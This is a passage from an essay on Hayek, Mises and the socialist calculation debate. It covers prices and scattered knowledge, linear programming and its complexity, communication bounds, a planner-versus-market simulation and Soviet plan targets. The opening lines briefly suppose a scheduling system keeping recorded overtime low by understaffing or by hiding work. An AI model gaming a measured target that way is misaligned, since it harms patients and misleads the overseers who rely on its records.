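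The hospital would then control only recorded overtime. The charge would stay low even if the system kept within the limit by leaving too few nurses on the wards or by assigning work that never appeared in the records. The hospital would also need some bad weeks to learn from. That may be acceptable for overtime, but if a single bad schedule could kill a patient, the hospital has to check each schedule before using it.

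## What did Hayek think a planner could never know?

Lange's board could see shortages and surpluses, but not the reasons for them or the opportunities that managers had missed. Hayek thought no reform of the board would cure this, because of the kind of knowledge an economy depends on. He made the argument in essays of 1937 and 1945 and extended it in a 1968 lecture. Together they contain three claims, which he did not always keep apart:

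- The knowledge needed to allocate resources is scattered among many people.
- People cannot put much of it into a report.
- Some of it does not exist until people compete and choose.

Each claim in the list is stronger than the one before it. A planner with enough clerks and telephones might collect scattered facts, but not facts that nobody can state or that nobody has discovered yet.

### Plans that fit together

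In "Economics and Knowledge" (1937), Hayek complained that economists called the facts of an economy "given" without saying to whom. He proposed that an economy is in equilibrium when people's plans are compatible, so that everyone could carry theirs out. His example was house building. If brickmakers are preparing for 100 houses while buyers are saving for 80, somebody's plan will fail whatever else happens.

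Textbook theory explained how people's plans fit together by assuming that everyone knew everything relevant. Hayek thought this assumed away what economists needed to explain, which was how people who each know a little come to make plans that fit. He called this problem the division of knowledge and compared it to the division of labor. He admitted that economists were "pretty much in the dark" about how people acquire the knowledge they need.

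Hayek points out in the essay that people's plans may be compatible only because they have failed to learn something, which is awkward for defenders of markets. Suppose a brickmaker has never heard of a pottery where the clay would be worth more. Nothing in the brickmaker's work reveals the mistake, so the clay can stay in the wrong use indefinitely. Hayek therefore distinguished equilibrium from the best use of resources. He suggested that a market needs owners with overlapping knowledge to get nearer the best use. One owner knows that clay can make bricks or tiles, another knows about tiles and pots, and the price of clay connects them.

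### Knowledge scattered among many people

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) accepted that a committee of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge. But he thought an economy also needs knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which cargo steamers are sailing half empty, and a manager knows that a machine is idle. Such facts may be useful for only a few days.

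Hayek doubted that statistics could convey local circumstances to a central office, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality. A report of 5,000 idle machine hours does not show which machines could do a particular job on Tuesday.

He gave a related answer to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who had argued that when consumers value finished goods, they also value the means of producing them. Hayek said a person can deduce the value of an oven from the value of bread only if they also know how many ovens there are and how people could use them. The same answer applies to a planner who tries to value iron by adding up the bread and shoes people would lose without it.

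*Against Hayek* (Cockshott and Cottrell, 2007) replies that companies now routinely centralize the kind of knowledge Hayek thought too local to collect. American Airlines' SABRE booking system brought together information about which flights had free seats. A database lists every part of an Airbus A340, though no person knows them all. These are good counterexamples to Hayek's remark about statistics, since a database can keep a separate entry for each seat or part.

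Whether knowledge is too scattered to collect is a factual question, and the answer may vary by industry. It would be evidence against Hayek if a central office could collect an industry's records and make decisions as well and as quickly as the people on the spot. Booking systems come close to this for airline seats, but airlines use them in an economy where markets already set prices for fuel, aircraft and crews.

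### Four users of tin

Hayek's tin example shows how he thought a market copes with scattered knowledge. He gave no figures, so imagine four groups of users who together buy 1,000 metric tons a month at $20 a kilo. Each group has some way of managing without tin, at a cost that only its members know:

| Users | Tin used (tons a month) | Cost of replacing a kilo of tin | Response to a price of $26 |
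|---|---|---|---|
| Pewter workshops | 100 | $22 | Switch to ceramic mugs |
| Canneries | 300 | $24 | Switch to glass jars |
| Bronze foundries | 200 | $35 | Keep buying tin |
| Solder makers | 400 | $70 | Keep buying tin |

Now a mine closes and the supply falls to 600 tons. Buyers bid up the price until some drop out. Once the price passes $24, the workshops and canneries have both switched, and the remaining users want exactly 600 tons. Say the price settles at $26.

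To respond correctly, a cannery manager needs to know only the price of tin and the cost of using jars instead. The manager doesn't need to know that a mine has closed, that solder makers exist, or how hard it would be for them to give up tin. The manager would do the same thing if a new industry had started buying 400 tons instead. As canneries order more jars, glass becomes more expensive, and other users of glass, including people who have never bought tin, use less of it.

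If an office knew only the totals and ordered every user to cut back by 40%, replacing the missing tin would cost $17.76 million a month, mostly because solder makers would have to replace 160 tons at $70 a kilo. When users respond to the $26 price instead, replacing it costs $9.4 million. The office could do equally well if it knew the four replacement costs, but users who expect rationing have a reason to exaggerate them. In a market, anyone who says they need tin has to pay $26 a kilo for it. *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge* describes a price as both a message about scarcity and a motive to act on it.

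### What prices leave out

Cockshott and Cottrell object that users of tin do need to know why the price has risen. Suppose the canneries would have to buy a $3 million bottling line before they could use jars. At $26 a kilo, jars would save them $2 a kilo, or $600,000 a month, so the line would pay for itself in five months. Today's price is the same whether the mine is exhausted or the miners are on strike. If the mine is exhausted, the canneries should buy the line. But if they buy it and the miners return after two months, when tin goes back to $20, they will have lost $1.8 million.

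A defender of Hayek could point to markets for future delivery. If dealers expect the strike to end soon, tin for delivery in six months will be cheaper than tin today, and the canneries can see the difference in price without knowing about the strike. But the dealers have to find out about the strike, and they will pay to do so only if they can profit from what they learn.

Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), showed that prices can't reveal everything when traders have to pay for information. In their model, traders buy a risky asset. Research can reveal part of its return in advance, but nobody can foresee the rest. Some traders pay for the research, while others infer from the price what those traders have learned.

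If the price revealed all the research, nobody would gain by paying for it, so everyone would stop. But then the price would reveal nothing, and somebody could profit by starting again. The market can settle only if something else also moves the price, such as random changes in supply, so that traders cannot read the research directly from it. When some traders do research and others do not, the model gives:

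uncertainty after seeing only the price = e^(2ac) × uncertainty after doing the research

Here uncertainty means the variance of the return, c is the cost of research, and a measures how much traders dislike risk. If a × c = 0.1, traders who rely on the price face about 22% more variance than those who do the research. The gap narrows as research gets cheaper.

This result rules out perfectly informative prices, but Hayek had not claimed that real markets have them. Grossman and Stiglitz cite him for the point that price systems matter only when information is costly, and they do not address whether a planner could do better.

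Cockshott and Cottrell also measure how much information prices lose. In an economy with 1,000 products, a full table of how much of each product goes into making every other has a million entries, but there are only 1,000 prices. They argue that businesses make up for some of this loss by watching orders and stocks. A supermarket, for example, may place many orders with its warehouse on a day when it changes few prices.

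They illustrate the point with a cup of coffee whose price changes once a year. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A customer gets about 0.004 bits of information from seeing that the price hasn't changed, and about 12 bits from seeing that it has risen by ten pence.

Hayek said too little about orders, and Cockshott and Cottrell admit that nobody has settled whether prices or quantities matter more. But their table would not have helped the office allocate the tin. It records the methods producers already use, and the canneries were not using jars before the mine closed, so it would not have included the $24 cost of switching to them.

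Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi accept much of Hayek's economics but reject the politics he based on it. In "Friedrich Hayek and the Market Algorithm" (2017), they treat the market as a way of processing information, and one that can fail. Traders study prices for hints about what others know, so a rise may attract buyers who expect another. If dealers hoarded tin for this reason and drove the price to $40, foundries would stop using it even though no more mines had closed. Prices also leave out costs that producers don't have to pay, such as the damage from a smelter's smoke. A government could therefore agree with Hayek that knowledge is scattered and still regulate the tin market.

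### Knowledge that people cannot report

People can often do things they cannot explain, such as riding a bicycle. Economists call this tacit knowledge. Bylund (2026), in *Austrian Economics and Knowledge*, finds the idea in Hayek's 1945 essay, but Hayek never uses the word "tacit" there. He objects to statistics mainly because they leave out details, such as the location and condition of every idle machine, which a clerk could list with enough time.

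Hayek said in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), that people's useful skills are not mainly ones they can "recite in detail or report to a government agency". Much of what they know is how to spot an opportunity, and they can use that ability only when prices show them what other people want.

A market can use such knowledge without anyone writing it down. A timber buyer who judges wood by its look and smell may be unable to state a rule for doing so, but can still offer $300 for one stack and $200 for another. The offers convey the buyer's judgment without the reasons for it. Econlib, an economics website, lists this among the useful features of prices.

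A newcomer who worked from written records and did as well as the experienced person would be evidence against this claim. There is some evidence of this kind. Cockshott and Cottrell point out that firms have long turned workers' skills into designs, software and control programs for machines, and license technologies to each other. But they concede that a record of a firm's inputs and outputs shows only that a result is possible. A steelmaker who sees a rival's figures learns that a furnace can run on less coal, but not how to run one that way.

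In *AI and Economic Calculation*, Kiesling defends Hayek by distinguishing knowledge from data. She defines knowledge as perception, interpretation and judgment, and argues that data appear only after people have acted on that knowledge. For example, a record that a family bought a car does not show what they would have done at twice the price. She is right that the record is incomplete, but it may still be good enough for a particular decision, and only a trial can show whether it is. What people can record has also changed before, and AI may change it again.

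### Knowledge that does not exist yet

In the 1968 lecture, Hayek observed that it would be absurd to hold a contest if everyone knew who would win. He thought economic competition was likewise useful because it uncovers facts that would otherwise stay unknown, including which things are worth producing at all. Lange used television sets to argue for planning, but a planner has no demand figures for a product that nobody has sold yet.

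In *New Paper*, a post announcing a handbook chapter, Kiesling distinguishes this difficulty, which she calls the "contextual" problem, from the "complexity" problem of coordinating people who each know different things. The contextual problem is that some of the relevant knowledge does not exist outside the market.

Bylund points out that producers have to commit resources before anyone can know how much buyers will value the product, so at that point an entrepreneur lacks this knowledge just as a planner would. He therefore attributes profit to bearing uncertainty rather than to knowing more, and asks whether Austrian economists have exaggerated the importance of knowledge problems. If he is right, a market's advantage at this stage is that many people can make different guesses, and those who guess badly lose money and stop.

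A planner could also make several guesses, for example by building rival plants to run the experiments that Barone thought a ministry would need. Hayek would reply that progress depends on people who try things the majority would have stopped. That is a serious problem for a ministry that must approve every experiment. But it concerns who has permission to experiment, and a ministry could choose to fund ideas it thinks unlikely to work.

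Hayek believed nobody could test the merits of competition in the cases that matter, because grading a market's discoveries would require already knowing what there was to discover. He thought people could only compare societies that use competition with those that do not.

Hayek gave up too soon on testing his claim that only competition can uncover facts such as how many people will buy a new product and at what price. Planners could make sealed forecasts of these facts before the product goes on sale. If their forecasts regularly did better than the bets of competing firms, that would count against his claim.

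Hayek also dismissed artificial tests in which the observer knows all the facts in advance. The economist Vernon Smith began running experiments of this kind in the 1950s. He gave each trader a private value or cost, and prices usually moved close to the equilibrium even though no trader could have calculated it. These results are good evidence that markets can use scattered knowledge, but they offer little evidence about whether markets can discover new facts, because Smith supplied all the relevant facts at the start.

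In the lecture, Hayek also conceded that an economy could produce more than a market does if someone could put all the knowledge that people have, or could acquire, into one computer. He considered this an unfair standard because nobody knew how to meet it.

### When the knowledge sits in one set of weights

An AI system's knowledge is mostly in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the system responds. Hayek wrote about millions of people, so applying his claims to a single system extends his argument.

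The claim that knowledge is scattered does not apply to what the system knows. A hospital that runs its own copy of a diagnostic system has all the weights in one place. But the knowledge needed to judge the system's work may still be scattered. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) describes a software developer who knows that a program keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, but sees only a technical trade-off. Managers know who the users are and how the delay might harm them. Gogoll argues that companies have no equivalent of prices to bring such knowledge together. In the hospital, doctors, nurses and patients may each see a different part of what is wrong with the system's advice.

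The claim that some knowledge does not yet exist applies to the AI system as well as its overseer. Suppose a new drug requires fewer hospital visits but causes more nausea. The system may estimate how many patients will accept this trade-off, but many of them will not know until they have tried the drug. The hospital therefore has a reason to wait for patients' choices on such questions, even if the system is far more capable than the hospital's staff.

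The claim that people cannot report much of what they know is the one that applies most directly to AI systems. The hospital can read every weight in the system and still be unable to say why the system marked a scan as cancerous. If the hospital asks the system, the answer may be no more reliable than a cyclist's account of how to balance.

However, the hospital can rerun the same system on thousands of altered scans, changing one feature at a time, to see which changes reverse the diagnosis. Lange's board could not run such tests on a steel industry. The tests do not require the system to explain anything, but the hospital learns only about the kinds of changes its staff thought to try.

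## How much computation and communication would it take to replace the market?

A computer that held everyone's knowledge would still have to turn it into a plan, a difficulty Hayek and Robbins raised in the 1930s. Mathematicians have since worked out roughly how much calculation this takes. They have also found lower bounds on how much people would have to tell the computer to get a good plan.

### Kantorovich's prices

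In 1938 a plywood trust in Leningrad asked the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich how to divide different kinds of logs among machines that handled each kind at a different speed. He realized that many planning problems had the same form, and published a way of solving them in 1939. The American mathematician George Dantzig independently arrived at the same kind of problem in 1947.

Mathematicians call it a linear program. Huiberts, in *Principles for Teaching Linear Programming*, writes it as:

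maximize c·x subject to Ax ≤ b

Here x is the plan, a list of how much of each product to make. The list c gives the value of one unit of each product, A is a table of the resources each unit uses, and b lists the resources available. The problem is linear because twice the output is worth twice as much and uses twice the resources.

Suppose a furniture factory makes x batches of chairs and y batches of tables a day. A batch of chairs counts for 3 and a batch of tables for 5, so the factory wants to maximize 3x + 5y. Three machines limit what it can make:

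- The lathe runs for 4 hours, and each batch of chairs needs 1 hour: x ≤ 4.
- The saw runs for 12 hours, and each batch of tables needs 2 hours: 2y ≤ 12.
- The sprayer runs for 18 hours, and a batch needs 3 hours for chairs or 2 hours for tables: 3x + 2y ≤ 18.

The best plan is 2 batches of chairs and 6 of tables, worth 6 + 30 = 36. It uses all the time on the saw and the sprayer, and half the time on the lathe.

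Kantorovich discovered that a best plan comes with a price for each resource. Here the price of an hour is 0 on the lathe, 1.5 on the saw and 1 on the sprayer. Each of these "shadow prices" is the gain from one extra hour. With another hour on the sprayer, the factory could make another third of a batch of chairs, worth 1. With another hour on the saw, it could make another half batch of tables, worth 2.5, but would have to give up chairs worth 1 to free the sprayer. Another hour on the lathe would gain nothing, because the lathe is already idle half the time.

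Mises argued that only trade in producer goods could reduce different resources to a common unit. Nobody trades machine hours in this factory, yet the manager can compare them using the prices that come from the plan. However, those prices are reliable only for small changes to the plan. If the sprayer ran for 24 hours, the factory could make 4 batches of chairs and 6 of tables. The lathe and the saw would then be fully busy, so extra spraying time would be worth nothing. A planner deciding whether to build a power station therefore cannot rely on prices computed for an economy without the station.

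### Finding a plan and checking one

The prices also show that no other plan is better. A batch of chairs uses machine time worth 3, and a batch of tables uses machine time worth 5. Neither product is worth more than the time it uses, so no plan can be worth more than all the available machine time, which is worth (4 × 0) + (12 × 1.5) + (18 × 1) = 36. The plan already achieves this. The plan and its prices together are a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets a weak checker confirm an answer without finding it again. Every linear program that has a best plan has such a certificate.

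Finding the best plan takes more work than checking it. On a graph, the factory's possible plans form a shape with five corners, and one of the corners is the best plan. The manager could try all five. But with 50 products, each with its own upper limit, there are more than a quadrillion corners. Good methods test very few of them, but they have to solve large systems of equations to do so. Checking a plan requires only multiplication and addition. For 10 million products with 100 inputs each, checking the quantities and then the prices takes about 2 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds.

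How much work a certificate saves depends on the problem. In *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration*, Strub (2026) designed a certificate that a list of a polyhedron's corners is complete. Checking it was typically at least 1.5 times faster than producing the list with standard software, and sometimes more than 5 times faster. That saving is useful, but a checker with a hundredth of the computing power would still take much longer to check the list than the more powerful system took to produce it.

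A certificate also can't show whether the reported data are true. Suppose the sprayer can run for 24 hours but the foreman reports 18. The plan worth 36 passes every check, although the factory could have made goods worth 42. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, an essay on Kantorovich's hopes for Soviet planning, Shalizi (2012) writes that people will lie to planners about what they have and what they can do, and that mathematics offers no good remedy.

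The planner also needs a way to set the values of 3 and 5. Kantorovich avoided this by fixing the proportions of the goods, for example two towels for every sheet, and maximizing output in those proportions. As Shalizi points out, the planner then has to choose the proportions instead.

### From an hour to a thousand years

Estimates of how long it would take to plan a whole economy range from an hour to a thousand years, mainly because they are for different tasks. Cockshott and Cottrell timed the easier task, finding a plan that balances.

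In their example, consumers want 20,000 tons of coal and 1,000 tons of bread. Mining the coal takes iron and more coal, and baking the bread takes corn and coal. The planner adds up these inputs, then the inputs needed to make those inputs, and so on. After 20 rounds the totals settle at 3,708 tons of iron, 34,896 tons of coal and 1,667 tons of corn.

A cheap computer from 2004 did this in 68 seconds for a million products with an average of 60 inputs each. Cockshott and Cottrell estimated that a 2006 processor would take about an hour for 10 million products with 2,000 inputs each. Scaling up their largest run on the older machine proportionally gives nearly five hours, which would still let a planner revise the plan every day.

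The calculation is quick because each product has only one recipe. The planner never has to decide whether to heat a bakery with coal or gas, or which of two mines should supply it.

Shalizi considered the harder task of finding the best plan. The economist Alec Nove had put the number of distinct products in the Soviet Union in 1983 at 12 million, and Shalizi supposed that a good program could solve a problem of that size in one second. But the plan must count a coat in Smolensk and a coat in Moscow as different goods, as Hayek had said. With a thousand locations, 12 million quantities become 12 billion. For n quantities and m limits, the standard methods came with a guarantee that the number of operations would be at most proportional to:

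(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

Here ε is the error the planner will accept. If the number of limits grows in proportion to the number of products, the total grows like n^3.5. A problem a thousand times larger then takes about 30 billion times as long, so if the original took one second, the larger one would take roughly a thousand years.

Accepting a rougher answer would not help much, because allowing an error of one part in a thousand instead of one in a million only halves the work. Computing only the prices and leaving the quantities to firms would not help either, because Shalizi knew of no method that finds the best prices faster than it finds the best plan.

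Shalizi's formula covers the worst case, and a real economy is unlikely to be that hard to plan. He considered splitting the problem into separate parts, but rejected the idea because every industry needs labor. Yet parts that share only a few resources are much easier to plan than parts that all affect each other directly. In 1960 Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published a method for such problems. A central office sets prices for the shared resources, each division works out its best plan at those prices, and the office combines the plans and revises the prices. This resembles Lange's trial and error, except that it is certain to find the best plan for a linear program eventually. It may take a great many rounds.

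A less ambitious planner would need far less computing. Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, proposed planning only necessities and revising the plan every night. In simulations, an ordinary computer could easily plan 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final ones. Samothrakis thought computing was no longer the difficulty, but that it was "still very valid" to object that a planner would not know what to compute.

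### Three results from 2026

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated solution to an old question about linear programs. Mathematicians had known since 1979 how to solve these programs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this size included the number of digits in the data. If the factory recorded 18.0374 hours of spraying instead of 18, the old methods might need more steps, as well as longer arithmetic at each step. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning that the limit on its number of steps depends only on the number of products and constraints.

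This settles a major question in mathematics but changes little for a planner. Economic data seldom have many digits, and under Shalizi's formula the computation required grows only slowly with precision. A polynomial bound can also be enormous, for example n^10.

The same release included a result about methods that, like Dantzig's, move from corner to corner along the edges of the shape. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that the number of steps on even the shortest route between two corners can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. Huiberts sees limited practical relevance in this, because the smallest example has 10^(10^19) dimensions and working software does not keep strictly to the corners.

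By early October, OpenAI had released a third result, on multiplying matrices (tables of numbers, such as A). *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists it as a method that multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 operations.

This matters for planning because in 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song showed that solving a linear program need not take much longer than multiplying two such tables. The best known exponent for that multiplication was then about 2.37, at which Shalizi's larger problem would take five months instead of a thousand years. An exponent of 2.25 could reduce this to about two months at best.

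We should not read these figures as forecasts. They start from Shalizi's generous assumption of one second, and the fastest multiplication methods have so much overhead that practical software does not use them. Also, in a table for an economy with 10 million products and 2,000 inputs each, 99.98% of the entries are zeros, which Cockshott and Cottrell's method skips. The planner could not use better arithmetic to find out whether the foreman was lying about the sprayer.

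### Problems harder than a linear program

Linear programs also leave out fixed costs. In one of Shalizi's examples, a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel however little it carries, so a half-full flight costs more than half as much as a full one.

Suppose a shipyard has 10 months of dock time, and each ship takes 6 months and is worth $12 million. The yard can finish only one ship, so the best plan is worth $12 million. For a ship's 6 months of dock time to cost at least as much as the ship is worth, the price must be at least $2 million a month. At $2 million a month, the full 10 months are worth $20 million. This price rules out any plan worth more than $20 million, but it doesn't show that $12 million is the best possible. The best plan is obvious with one kind of ship, but a planner facing thousands of such decisions may be unable to find the best plan, or to recognize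 it.

A planner who wanted to reproduce the market's result would have to find a general equilibrium. This can be harder than solving a linear program because there is no single objective. Everyone pursues their own aims, and their incomes depend on the prices.

A 2006 theorem by Xiaotie Deng and Li-Sha Huang concerns finding the equilibrium with the greatest total welfare in economies where people want goods in fixed proportions, like the bread and butter in Scarf's example. Cockshott and Cottrell cite it as proof that finding an equilibrium can take exponentially long, which is a broader claim than the theorem supports.

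Later research found that computing any equilibrium can be as hard as the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. Each of these problems is known to have a solution, which can be reached by following a path. Each step is easy, but the path may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. Checking a proposed equilibrium is much easier, since it only requires adding up what people would buy and sell at those prices.

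Cockshott and Cottrell argue that if computers cannot find the equilibrium, traders cannot either, because the number of traders grows in proportion to the economy while the work grows exponentially. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks markets reach a textbook equilibrium, but Mises and Hayek both thought real markets never finish adjusting. Markets may also only come close to equilibrium, which takes less computation. Shalizi cites work by Rob Axtell in which people who trade in pairs get close to equilibrium prices in roughly n² steps, though the outcome depends on who happened to trade with whom.

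Cockshott and Cottrell call the equilibrium problem NP-hard, which means it is at least as difficult as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, *Computational foundations of the human world*, 2026). Computer scientists long suspected that a standard NP-hard problem must take exponential time to solve. Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its models had disproved this, a claim independent researchers were still examining. If the disproof holds, the time needed to solve NP-hard problems may grow more slowly with their size than Cockshott and Cottrell assumed, although nobody has found a polynomial-time method for them.

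Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026), in *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, suggest a much stronger limit. They turn Mises's account of human action into logical axioms and derive results such as the law of diminishing marginal utility, adding premises that Mises had left unstated. A proof-checking program confirms that the basic axioms do not contradict each other. They then describe a problem called CALC, which is to decide whether a given economy has a feasible allocation that reaches a given policy target.

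Komendarczyk and colleagues expect CALC to be undecidable, which means that no program could answer it correctly in every case. They sketch an argument for this but do not prove it. To prove it, they would have to add production to the axioms and then show that some economy can imitate any computer program. A general method for CALC could then be used to tell whether any program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always do this, so no general method for CALC could exist.

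Even a complete proof would not show that planning any particular economy is impossible. It would cover every economy that the axioms allow, with no limit on size or duration, while a planner has to plan only one economy by a deadline. If the number of possible plans is finite, a program could in principle check them all, though this might take longer than the age of the universe. In a follow-up essay, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi described the planner's difficulties as a matter of "complexity, not computability".

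### What people would have to tell the planner

All these estimates assume that the data have already arrived. Hamilton and colleagues distinguish where information starts out from where the computing happens. In an election, for example, preferences are scattered among the voters, but one commission counts the votes.

Cockshott and Cottrell tried to count the messages an economy needs. In their model of a market, firms ask suppliers for prices, receive quotes, send orders and get delivery notes. If n firms have m suppliers each, and each number takes b bits, one round takes:

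4 × n × m × (b + 2) bits

With a million firms, 50 suppliers each and 30-bit numbers, this is about 800 megabytes. State firms would send the planner their recipes once and would not need to ask each other for prices. After that, the plan would need about half as many bits per round as the market.

Either amount is trivial for a modern network, so the volume of routine messages is not a serious objection to planning. But the model assumes that every firm has one recipe, rarely changes it, and reports it honestly. Like their table of inputs, the model leaves out the canneries' cost of switching to glass.

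From 1960 on, the economist Leonid Hurwicz studied how short the messages could be if people kept their preferences to themselves. Imagine that someone announces a list of prices and trades. Each person compares it with their own preferences and possessions and answers yes or no, and the proposal stands if everyone says yes. With N people and L goods, the announcement for a competitive market has to contain:

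(L − 1) + (N − 1)(L − 1) = N(L − 1) numbers

The first term is for the prices, since one good serves as the unit. The second is for the trades. Each person's budget determines their last trade, and the last person's trades follow from everyone else's. For Pareto's economy of 100 people and 700 goods, that is 69,900 numbers. Hurwicz, and separately Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter in 1974, showed that a process that always reaches an efficient outcome cannot use fewer. (An outcome is efficient if nobody could gain without someone else losing.)

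Their results apply only to processes in which messages vary smoothly with the economy they describe. Without this restriction, we could make any announcement look shorter by packing two numbers into one, for example by alternating the digits of 317 and 245 to get 321475.

These results explain why prices coordinate people so compactly, but they favor markets over planning less than they may seem to. They count what people need to confirm an outcome, but don't cover how anyone finds it. Lange's board could announce the prices just as well. Prices also lose their compactness when fixed costs or other factors make large-scale production cheaper per unit. Xavier Calsamiglia showed in 1977 that no fixed number of figures is always enough in such economies.

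Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal extended this work to indivisible goods in 2006. Suppose an airport has a morning slot and an evening slot. One airline, North, needs both, so it values the pair at $3 million and a single slot at nothing. Its rival, South, needs only one and values either slot, or both, at $2 million. North should get the pair, but no separate prices for the two slots would produce this result. Each slot would have to cost at least $2 million to keep South from buying it, so the pair would cost at least $4 million, which is more than North would pay.

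Prices for packages can solve the problem if they differ between the airlines. Suppose the pair costs North $2.5 million and a single slot costs it nothing, while any package costs South $2 million. North can gain at most $0.5 million, by buying the pair, and South cannot gain by buying anything. No division of the slots brings in more than $2.5 million. The total value of any allocation is what the airlines pay plus what they gain, so it can't be more than $3 million. Giving North the pair achieves that total.

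Nisan and Segal proved that any conversation that establishes an efficient allocation must also give an observer enough information to work out prices that support it, even if nobody mentions a price. This partly supports Mises, since nobody could know that an allocation was efficient without also being able to work out such prices. But a planner could get these prices by asking people questions, without any trade in producer goods. An overseer could reasonably ask an AI system that claims to have found an efficient allocation to show its prices, though Nisan and Segal were not writing about AI.

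However, the list of prices can be very long, because the number of possible packages grows from three with two slots to more than a quadrillion with 50. Nisan and Segal showed that, in the worst case, two buyers must send at least as many bits as there are ways to choose half the items. For 50 items, that is about 126 trillion bits, or 16 terabytes. Giving everything to whichever of the two buyers values the whole collection more highly guarantees at least half the possible value, but the number of bits needed to guarantee even slightly more than half can grow exponentially with the number of items.

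Faster computers cannot get around this limit, because it concerns how much information people must communicate. It applies equally to planners, auctions and markets. But it assumes that any package of items might be especially valuable to someone, which is not true of most goods. When buyers treat the items as substitutes rather than as parts of a set, one price per item is enough. However, all these counts assume that people answer honestly, so the real burden may be greater.

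### A planner against two simulated markets

Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a planner with two markets in artificial economies, each with 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner sees consumer demand with an average error of about 3% and calculates the inputs needed to meet it. In the ordinary market, firms adjust their output and prices respond to shortages over ten rounds. The "meta-market" also smooths prices more and has a larger reserve supply. A separate part of the program scores each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality and pollution. Lower scores are better:

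| Simulated economies | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training cases | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| 5 test cases | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| 100 additional cases | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |

The planner won in every case. Fernández Salguero also ran a short search for combinations of problems, such as corruption, bad data and cyberattacks, that would reverse the result, and found none. In the closest case, which began with a shortage of capacity, the planner scored 0.237 and the meta-market 0.318 (lower is better).

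But Fernández Salguero warns that the design favors the planner. The planner has the true table of inputs, while the market's firms neither use the table nor buy inputs from each other. The program also assigns the 140 firms to sectors at random, which leaves about 59 of the 150 sectors without a producer on average. No firm can enter an empty sector. The program also sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero. Running another hundred cases cannot correct these biases, because every case has them.

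The simulation shows that the arithmetic is easy at this scale. A larger test of the input calculations alone, with 2,600 sectors, took less than a hundredth of a second. The simulation is much weaker evidence about Hayek's problem, because the planner receives most of its data directly from the program.

In a separate experiment, people could exaggerate their needs by 15% to 140%. Exaggerating usually left them worse off, and the auditor caught 91% of the exaggerations. But the program had given the auditor an independent estimate of each person's real needs, and a planner with estimates that good would have much less reason to ask people what they need.

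## What happened when planners set targets for managers who knew more than they did?

From the end of the 1920s until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its planners set targets largely from figures that factories and farms reported about themselves. They rarely had independent estimates like the simulated auditor's.

### How the plan worked

Padgett (2012), in *The Politics of Communist Economic Reform*, describes the Soviet chain of command. The country's leader chose the priorities, usually heavy industry and defense. The State Planning Commission (Gosplan) worked out how much of each major material each industry should get. Ministries then turned those totals into orders for individual enterprises, typically to make a certain number of tons of a product that year.

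Gosplan's main tool was the material balance, a table for one product with its sources on one side and its uses on the other. Suppose the mills and warehouses can supply 100 tons of steel, but the ministries ask for 110. Gosplan can cut a ministry's share or order the mills to make 10 more tons. Making more steel takes more coal, so the coal table no longer balances, and mining more coal takes steel.

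Cockshott and Cottrell's computer could repeat such a calculation until the totals stopped changing. Berliner reports in *The Contribution of the Soviet Archives* that Gosplan had a staff of only 900 in the early 1930s. The staff worked by hand and could not trace every shortage through the economy, so factories often received orders without the materials to carry them out.

Berliner adds that Stalin repeatedly raised or cut investment targets by large amounts for no apparent economic reason. Some of the damage therefore came from the dictator rather than from missing prices or scattered knowledge, which makes the Soviet record an imperfect test of what Mises and Hayek predicted.

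Managers had strong reasons to meet their targets. Harrison (2010) reports in *Forging Success* that a factory director who missed a monthly target by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20% to 50% of base salary, and in some cases up to 200%. Repeated failure could also ruin a director's career.

Directors therefore wanted easy targets, and the simplest way to get one was to understate what the factory could produce. Tony Cliff, a Marxist critic of the Soviet system, quotes a factory's head of planning who saw no reason to "go in for charity" by telling the authorities the plant's true capacity. Planners expected this and could respond by demanding more than a factory said it could make. But if they added 10% to every figure, an honest director who reported a capacity of 100 tons would get an impossible target of 110.

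### Why a good year could be costly

Planners also learned about a factory from its results, and this gave managers a reason to hold back. Suppose a mill can make 110 tons a year and has a target of 100. The manager gets 2,000 rubles for meeting the target, plus 100 rubles for each ton above it. Each ton beyond 100 costs the manager extra trouble worth 30 rubles. Next year's target will be whatever the mill makes this year. After subtracting the trouble, the manager's gains are:

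| Output | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 tons in both years | 2,700 | 1,700 | 4,400 |
| 100 tons, then 110 | 2,000 | 2,700 | 4,700 |

The manager does better by making only 100 tons in the first year, and the country loses 10 tons of steel. Economists call this the ratchet effect because a raised target does not easily come down.

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, studied a firm that looks many years ahead and knows how its results will affect its targets. In a simple version, the planner raises the next target by a fraction λ of the amount by which the firm beat the last one. An extra ton this year is then worth only:

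b ÷ (1 + λ/r)

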